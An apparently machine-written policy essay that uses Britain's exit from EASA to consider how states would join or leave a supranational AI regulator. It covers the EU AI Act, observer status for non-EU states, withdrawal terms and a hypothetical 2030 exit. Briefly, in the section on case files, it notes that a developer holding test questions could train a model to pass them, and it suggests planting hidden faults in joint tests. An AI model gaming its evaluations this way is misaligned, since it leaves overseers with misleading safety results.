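Before Brexit, one of the main arguments for staying in EASA was that the CAA could not cope alone. That argument is now much weaker because the UK did well in its 2022 ICAO audit and the CAA works smoothly with EASA, although applicants still complain about delay.

The UK cannot recover what it has already spent on rebuilding, so the case for returning depends on future costs. A hundred certification specialists would cost the CAA about £10.5 million a year, while Britain's total payments to EASA before it left, including industry fees, may have been around £15 million. Based on these rough figures, rejoining would probably save little on regulators' salaries. Most of the savings would go to firms and pilots that no longer needed a second approval.

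A maintenance annex would require a competent CAA, because EASA could rely on British inspections only if the CAA did them well. But competence probably won't decide whether the EU agrees to an annex, since the EU has not cited poor inspections as a reason for refusing.

If the UK returned to EASA, its experienced specialists would give it influence in working groups that decide by consensus. But the CAA would probably lose many of them, as it did after 2003. A later government might also withdraw again, and pro-Brexit campaigners have already formed new groups to oppose rejoining the EU. The CAA could keep a core design team in case of another withdrawal, but that would reduce the savings from returning.

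How far British rules diverge from the EU's may matter more than the number of specialists. The differences are now mostly editorial, so the UK would have little to undo. But the Department for Transport's *aviation safety regulatory framework targeted stakeholder consultation* describes leaving the EU as an opportunity to revise the rules, and the government wants to cut industry's administrative costs by 25% by the end of this parliament. The Civil Aviation Bill would let the CAA make safety rules faster, according to the department's *New laws set to modernise aviation and better protect passengers*. Rejoining will stay fairly simple if the CAA uses that power mainly to copy EASA's amendments. But if it writes different requirements, British firms will design products and train staff to meet them, and some would have to pay to change back if the UK rejoined.

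## What would joining and leaving involve for a supranational AI body?

No supranational body approves AI models before release as EASA certifies aircraft. The nearest equivalent in late 2026 is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Three non-EU states take part in the discussions around it without a vote, and companies from any country must follow the rules if they sell in the EU. A state that left a stronger body, with the power to approve models, would have to replace staff, files and recognition, as the UK did after leaving EASA. It would have less time than the UK had, and no equivalent of the Chicago Convention to rely on.

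### How non-EU states take part in EU AI governance

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates risky ones such as recruitment. It also sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and AI agents. National authorities enforce much of the Act, but only the Commission, through its AI Office, supervises these models.

Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian ministry note in a database of EU law, describes procedures that let the Commission demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it and forbid the provider from logging the access. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formally opening proceedings. But a developer does not need a certificate from the AI Office before releasing a model.

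The Act was not yet part of the EEA Agreement on 12 November 2026, so it did not apply in Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Norway had planned to have its own AI law in force by late summer. The government now hopes to present a bill in spring 2027, but the timing depends on talks with the EU, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). In October the government began consulting on amendments the EU had made to the Act in July. Norway had no vote on them, as Teige (2026) pointed out in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*.

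The Commission's exclusive power over general-purpose models is one obstacle. The ministry concluded in 2024 that the EEA decision would need special wording for this transfer of authority, and that the Norwegian parliament would have to consent (Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*). Another obstacle is that policing and border control fall outside the EEA Agreement.

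When the European Commission proposed extending the EU's crypto-asset rules to the EEA, it copied an arrangement from financial services that gives the EFTA Surveillance Authority a role alongside the EU's supervisors. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the Authority might formally take decisions about a Norwegian AI model while the AI Office did the technical work. This would affect few companies, since the ministry knows of few, if any, Norwegian providers of such models.

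The three states also have a backlog of EU law to adopt. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) counted 595 acts awaiting incorporation in April, down from 615 six months earlier. Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur de Bruxelles pour leur retard* put the backlog at a record 671 in September, so the two counts may use different definitions. Nicolas von Lingen, the Commission official responsible for the EEA, said the Agreement did not make delay inevitable. If the AI Act took as long as the 2018 Basic Regulation, it would take effect in the three states in mid-2030.

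Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein already attend the European AI Board, which advises the Commission and coordinates national authorities. The *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024) make them observers, who may speak and offer expertise but not vote. The chair can exclude observers from an item or a whole meeting at members' request, and excluded observers then receive minutes without the restricted items. According to its minutes, the board later set up a sub-group to review these rules.

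The three states had to adopt EU law before they could take part in EASA, but they joined the AI Board before adopting the AI Act. Their officials can therefore learn about the Board's guidance before they have to apply it. However, the states are observers whom the chair can exclude, so their position is weaker than that of a non-voting member of EASA's management board. Lacking a vote matters little, because the AI Board only gives advice and tries to reach consensus. The European Parliament and the Council made the main decisions when they wrote the Act.

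Switzerland is not adopting the AI Act. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI Convention, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. OFCOM, the Swiss federal communications office, says most changes to Swiss law should be sector-specific. A bill covering transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment will go to consultation in spring 2027. *Switzerland outlines regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm Lenz & Staehelin, had expected a draft by the end of 2026. It also noted that the government wanted to stay aligned with its main trading partners.

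The treaty package now before the Swiss parliament would not bring Switzerland into the AI Act either. Its three new agreements cover electricity, health and food safety, according to Swissinfo's *Bundesrat übergibt EU-Vertragspaket dem Parlament*. Some AI rules do reach Switzerland through aviation, because the annex to its air transport agreement with the EU already includes the AI Act's amendment to the Basic Regulation.

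The UK has no seat on the AI Board. Its main contribution is the AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. The institute tests advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, often before release. It relies on developers' voluntary cooperation and was not set up as a regulator. It also works with similar institutes abroad and with the EU's AI Office. The board's rules would let the AI Office admit the UK as an observer if that served the EU's interests.

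### Why companies must follow EU rules wherever they are based

The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU if they place systems or models on the EU market, or if people in the EU use the output, as Mondaq's *AI Act Beyond The EU* explains. A Norwegian company that sells an AI system in Germany has to comply now, although Norway has no AI law. Most non-EU providers of general-purpose models must also appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

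In November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission could do this without the United States joining anything. In aviation, by contrast, a British design firm came under a different authority when the UK left EASA.

If a state left an AI body with similar reach, its developers would therefore still have to follow the body's rules in the remaining members' markets, but not elsewhere. Control through market access has limits, however, because a developer can withhold a product from the EU or keep its strongest model for its own research. Someone abroad can still use a model that isn't sold in the EU to attack computers there.

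### What treaties and proposals provide

Early proposals borrowed heavily from aviation. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) suggested an international organisation that would certify states' regulation of AI rather than individual companies or models. Member states would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified states, which would give non-members a commercial reason to join. This scheme resembled ICAO's audits of national regulators more than EASA's certification of designs.

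Non-European states can join the Council of Europe's AI Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. Those that helped negotiate it, such as the United States and Japan, can become full parties without joining the Council of Europe. Other states need an invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties. A party can leave with about three months' notice, which is adequate because the treaty leaves regulation to national governments and no central body has to hand back its work.

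*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a much stricter arrangement. The draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, centres on a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. A state could leave with twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to help certify that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards.

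| Agreement | Notice | What the departing state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI Convention | About three months | Notify the Council's Secretary General |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | Explain which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk |
| Treaty on European Union | Two years, unless the parties agree otherwise | Negotiate the terms of withdrawal |
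| Scher and colleagues' draft | Twelve months | Help to certify that it cannot build dangerous AI |

The condition in the last row addresses the main danger, which is that a state might leave to build what the treaty forbids. But it also requires the most cooperation from a government that has just decided to withdraw. A state with its own chips and developers could refuse, and the other parties would then have to impose sanctions, use force, or accept the result.

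### Why states leave, and what it costs them

In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas examined 493 international organisations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals, or roughly three a year. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from other members', when other states had left, and when the organisation had few democratic members; nationalism was not the main explanation.

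*Exit from International Organizations* (2025) argues that states often use exit to bargain for changes to an institution. It also finds that leaving harms a state's reputation and its cooperation elsewhere. An AI body that receives notice of withdrawal should therefore find out whether the government wants different terms or intends to leave.

Britain's departure from EASA does not fit the bargaining explanation well. Ministers had no demand that EASA could have met, because they objected to EU law and the EU court in general. An AI body tied to a wider political union would also risk losing members over objections to the union. A body created by a stand-alone treaty would face less of this risk, but it would also lack the trade and other benefits that give governments a reason to stay.

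These findings are averages across very different organisations, many of little economic importance. They are weak evidence about a body that regulates a technology its members regard as vital to their power. A single departure from such a body could do much more damage.

### Participation without a vote

An AI body could give non-members a seat, access to documents and the right to send experts, while reserving votes for full members. This arrangement works best where specialists settle questions by consensus, as they usually do in EASA. Non-members also need to contribute early. In Stortinget's *Dokument 19*, a Norwegian parliamentary working group argued that parliament should discuss EU proposals while Norway can still influence them.

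The main objection is that states with leading AI developers would have to let others decide whether some of their most valuable companies could release a product. Norway has few such companies. Johnson's government rejected similar terms for aviation, and a state with a stronger AI industry would probably find them harder to accept.

The body could make the terms more attractive to non-members by promising them a written answer to every technical objection and a seat at any discussion of a model from their territory. Members may resist the second promise because they might want to discuss an investigation without the company's government present. If non-members get too many rights, states will also have less reason to accept the duties of full membership.

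### Keeping expertise at home

The CAA lost most of its certification staff after EASA opened and was still recruiting specialists in 2026. To avoid a similar loss, an AI body could require every member to keep a team able to evaluate a leading model. The team would need regular work, such as leading some of the body's own evaluations, because testing methods go out of date quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute could probably already meet this requirement.

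Duplication would be expensive. If the body had 300 specialists and each of its 20 members kept 15 of its own, members would pay for another 300 people partly to repeat the body's work. Good evaluators are also scarce, and AI companies can pay them more than governments can. Small states could share a team.

National teams would also make threats to leave more credible. But a government may leave even if it lacks specialists, as the UK's did, and the public then has to depend on a regulator that is still rebuilding.

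### Notice and case files

A notice period should give the departing state time to take over the supervision of its developers. The state would need evaluation reports, incident reports, the conditions attached to approvals and the details of any open investigation. Without these, its regulator would have to ask the developers what concerns the previous regulator had.

Some files would be hard to hand over to a departing state. The EU's procedures protect trade secrets, and the AI Office's files may contain confidential information about several companies. Test questions are also sensitive, because a developer that obtained them could train a model to pass the tests. The body could transfer its files on the departing state's own developers, with other companies' secrets removed, and keep unpublished tests unless the two sides agreed to continue sharing them. It would be wise to settle these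 rules when a state joins, because neither side knows yet which side the rules will favour.

A long notice period can give a state time to change its mind, but it does not guarantee an orderly exit. President Biden cancelled a US notice of withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2021, before it took effect. The United States gave a year's notice again in January 2025, but President Trump ordered an immediate halt to payments and the recall of American officials working with the WHO.

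The treaty should keep a departing member's duties, including inspections and incident reports, in force until its last day. The remaining members could make later recognition depend on whether the state had complied, though this would have little influence on a government that did not want recognition.

### Temporary validity of existing approvals

The AI Act has a transition period comparable to the two years during which the UK continued to accept EASA approvals. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the EU's July 2026 amendments postponed many duties for high-risk systems but left those for general-purpose models unchanged.

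If a state left an AI body, a similar rule could protect hospitals, banks and others that had built services on an approved model. Otherwise, a political decision could force them to switch models immediately, even though the model had not changed.

However, a developer that released a major version every four months would release six in two years. An approval that covered all six would apply to versions that nobody had evaluated. Even a single model can become more dangerous when its developer gives it new tools or more computing time for each task.

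The approval should therefore cover only a named version and the conditions under which the body tested it. It could last six months for new customers and longer for existing ones, and lapse after a major change or a serious incident. Developers would object that they cannot always predict which changes will count as major. Aviation regulators also have to judge the size of a change, but they have had decades to agree on their categories.

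### Recognition after exit

A departing state will usually want the remaining members to accept its approvals. The EU agreed to accept the UK's approvals of aircraft parts and small design changes, but not of most larger changes, and the UK's Civil Aviation Authority has had few projects on which to demonstrate its competence. Waiting for a regulator to handle enough cases would also be a poor way to build confidence in AI regulators.

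Two AI institutes can compare results faster than aviation regulators can, because both can test the same model at the same time. The exit terms could require joint tests every few months and set out what results would lead to recognition. The institutes might agree and still both be wrong, if they share a method that misses the same danger, so the tests should include models with deliberately hidden faults.

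The remaining members can also recognise a former member's standards unilaterally, as the EU did for data protection after Brexit. It found British protections adequate, which let personal data continue to flow to the UK. The EU limited the original finding to four years and later renewed it, and in April 2026 the EEA Joint Committee added the renewed finding to the EEA Agreement. A time limit gives the remaining members a regular chance to check whether standards have fallen, but it leaves companies less certain about the future.

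The AI Act allows testing organisations in a non-EU state to do the same work on high-risk systems as EU ones if that state has an agreement with the EU. This provision does not cover the AI Office's supervision of general-purpose models.

The counterargument to generous recognition is that other members may also leave if a departing state can keep full market access while escaping contributions and inspections. The EU has used a similar argument about the benefits of membership since 2018. But if recognition depended on continued testing and incident reports, the departing state would keep most of its safety duties. Refusing recognition to a competent regulator only to discourage other departures would make companies pay for a second evaluation with little benefit to safety.

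### Where the comparison with aviation fails

After the UK left EASA, it could still rely on the Chicago Convention and ICAO's minimum standards. No treaty sets comparable technical standards for AI regulators or requires one state to accept another's approval of an AI system. The Council of Europe's convention on AI sets general principles but does not specify how to test a model.

Switzerland may try to fill part of this gap. Members of its parliament want the government to use the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 to promote common minimum standards for extreme risks from the most capable models. The government is ready to accept their motions, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. It had rejected an earlier motion for international rules on severe risks, though it shared part of that motion's aim (Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss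 zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026)). A summit agreement would fall well short of a convention with annexes and audits.

Until such standards exist, an AI body would have to write its own fallback terms, because it could not rely on another treaty to supply them as the UK and the EU could in 2020. These terms could require a former member to keep reporting serious incidents and to maintain a minimum level of security for its developers' models.

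AI also changes faster than aircraft. An airliner design can stay in service for decades, so a regulator that loses a year has time to recover. AI developers replace their leading models within months. Slow recruitment like the CAA's would do more harm at an AI regulator, because a team that took five years to build would have missed many generations of models. Retaining expertise is therefore more important than in aviation, and long-lasting approvals are less useful.

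The small number of states with leading AI developers is a more serious problem. After the UK left, EASA still had Airbus and large engine makers to oversee, and France and Germany remained members. Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China. If either country left an AI body, the body might lose much of what it was set up to regulate. The remaining members could still control access to their own markets, but not research done outside them.

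Airbus and Rolls-Royce moved some work out of Britain to stay under EASA, but an AI company could move to the departing state if its rules were looser. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are far easier to move across a border than a factory. A treaty might therefore prohibit members from transferring unapproved models to a state that has given notice that it will leave. Companies would have good reason to object if the ban stopped routine work between their own offices.

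The practical lessons of Brexit still apply under these conditions. Any regulator needs its own specialists and records, and companies need to know which approvals remain valid. Brexit is weaker evidence that a country could leave an AI body without an obvious effect on safety, because British aviation had mature international standards, a long-established regulator and products that changed slowly. An AI body would have none of these advantages at first.

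### If a state with a leading developer gave notice

Suppose an AI body with 20 members must approve every leading model before release. A member state gives notice on 1 January 2030 that it will leave at the end of the year. That state's main developer has one approved model on the market and another under evaluation. The treaty contains the provisions described above.

| Period | What the departing state does | What the remaining members do |
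|---|---|---|
| January to March | States whether it wants changes to the treaty, and starts recruiting | Open talks, and continue to evaluate the new model |
| April to June | Receives files on its own developer | Remove other companies' secrets, and plan joint tests |
| July to September | Evaluates models alongside the body | Compare results, and decide which tests to keep sharing |
| October to December | Takes over incident reports and open investigations | Decide on temporary recognition, and tell users which approvals remain valid |

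The size of the national team would largely determine whether twelve months was enough. For example, a state that needs 60 evaluators and can add three a month, net of departures, would reach 60 in ten months if it had kept 30. If it had kept only six, it would need 18 months and would be short of staff for the first six months after leaving. It might then have to contract work back to the body, as some people suggested the CAA should do with EASA.

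The new model would be the hardest case. If the evaluation finished before December, the approval could last for a limited time. Otherwise, the developer could sell the model at home as soon as the new national regulator allowed it, but would still need the body's approval to sell it in the other 19 states. The government might be tempted to approve it quickly to show that leaving had worked. If the joint tests showed a serious danger, publishing the results would make a quick approval harder to defend.

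During the year, the state might also offer to stay in return for a greater say over its own developer's models. The other members would have to weigh that offer against the resentment of states that have no developer. Letting the state cancel its notice would keep this option open. To prevent repeated threats, the treaty could make a state that cancels wait several years before giving notice again, although that might push a dissatisfied government to leave the first time.

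If the state stopped cooperating in January, the body could keep its copies of the files, withdraw approvals it could no longer check and close members' markets to the developer. But it could not evaluate a model that the developer kept in that state. To keep some influence there, the members would need other leverage, such as control over chips or data centres the developer depended on.
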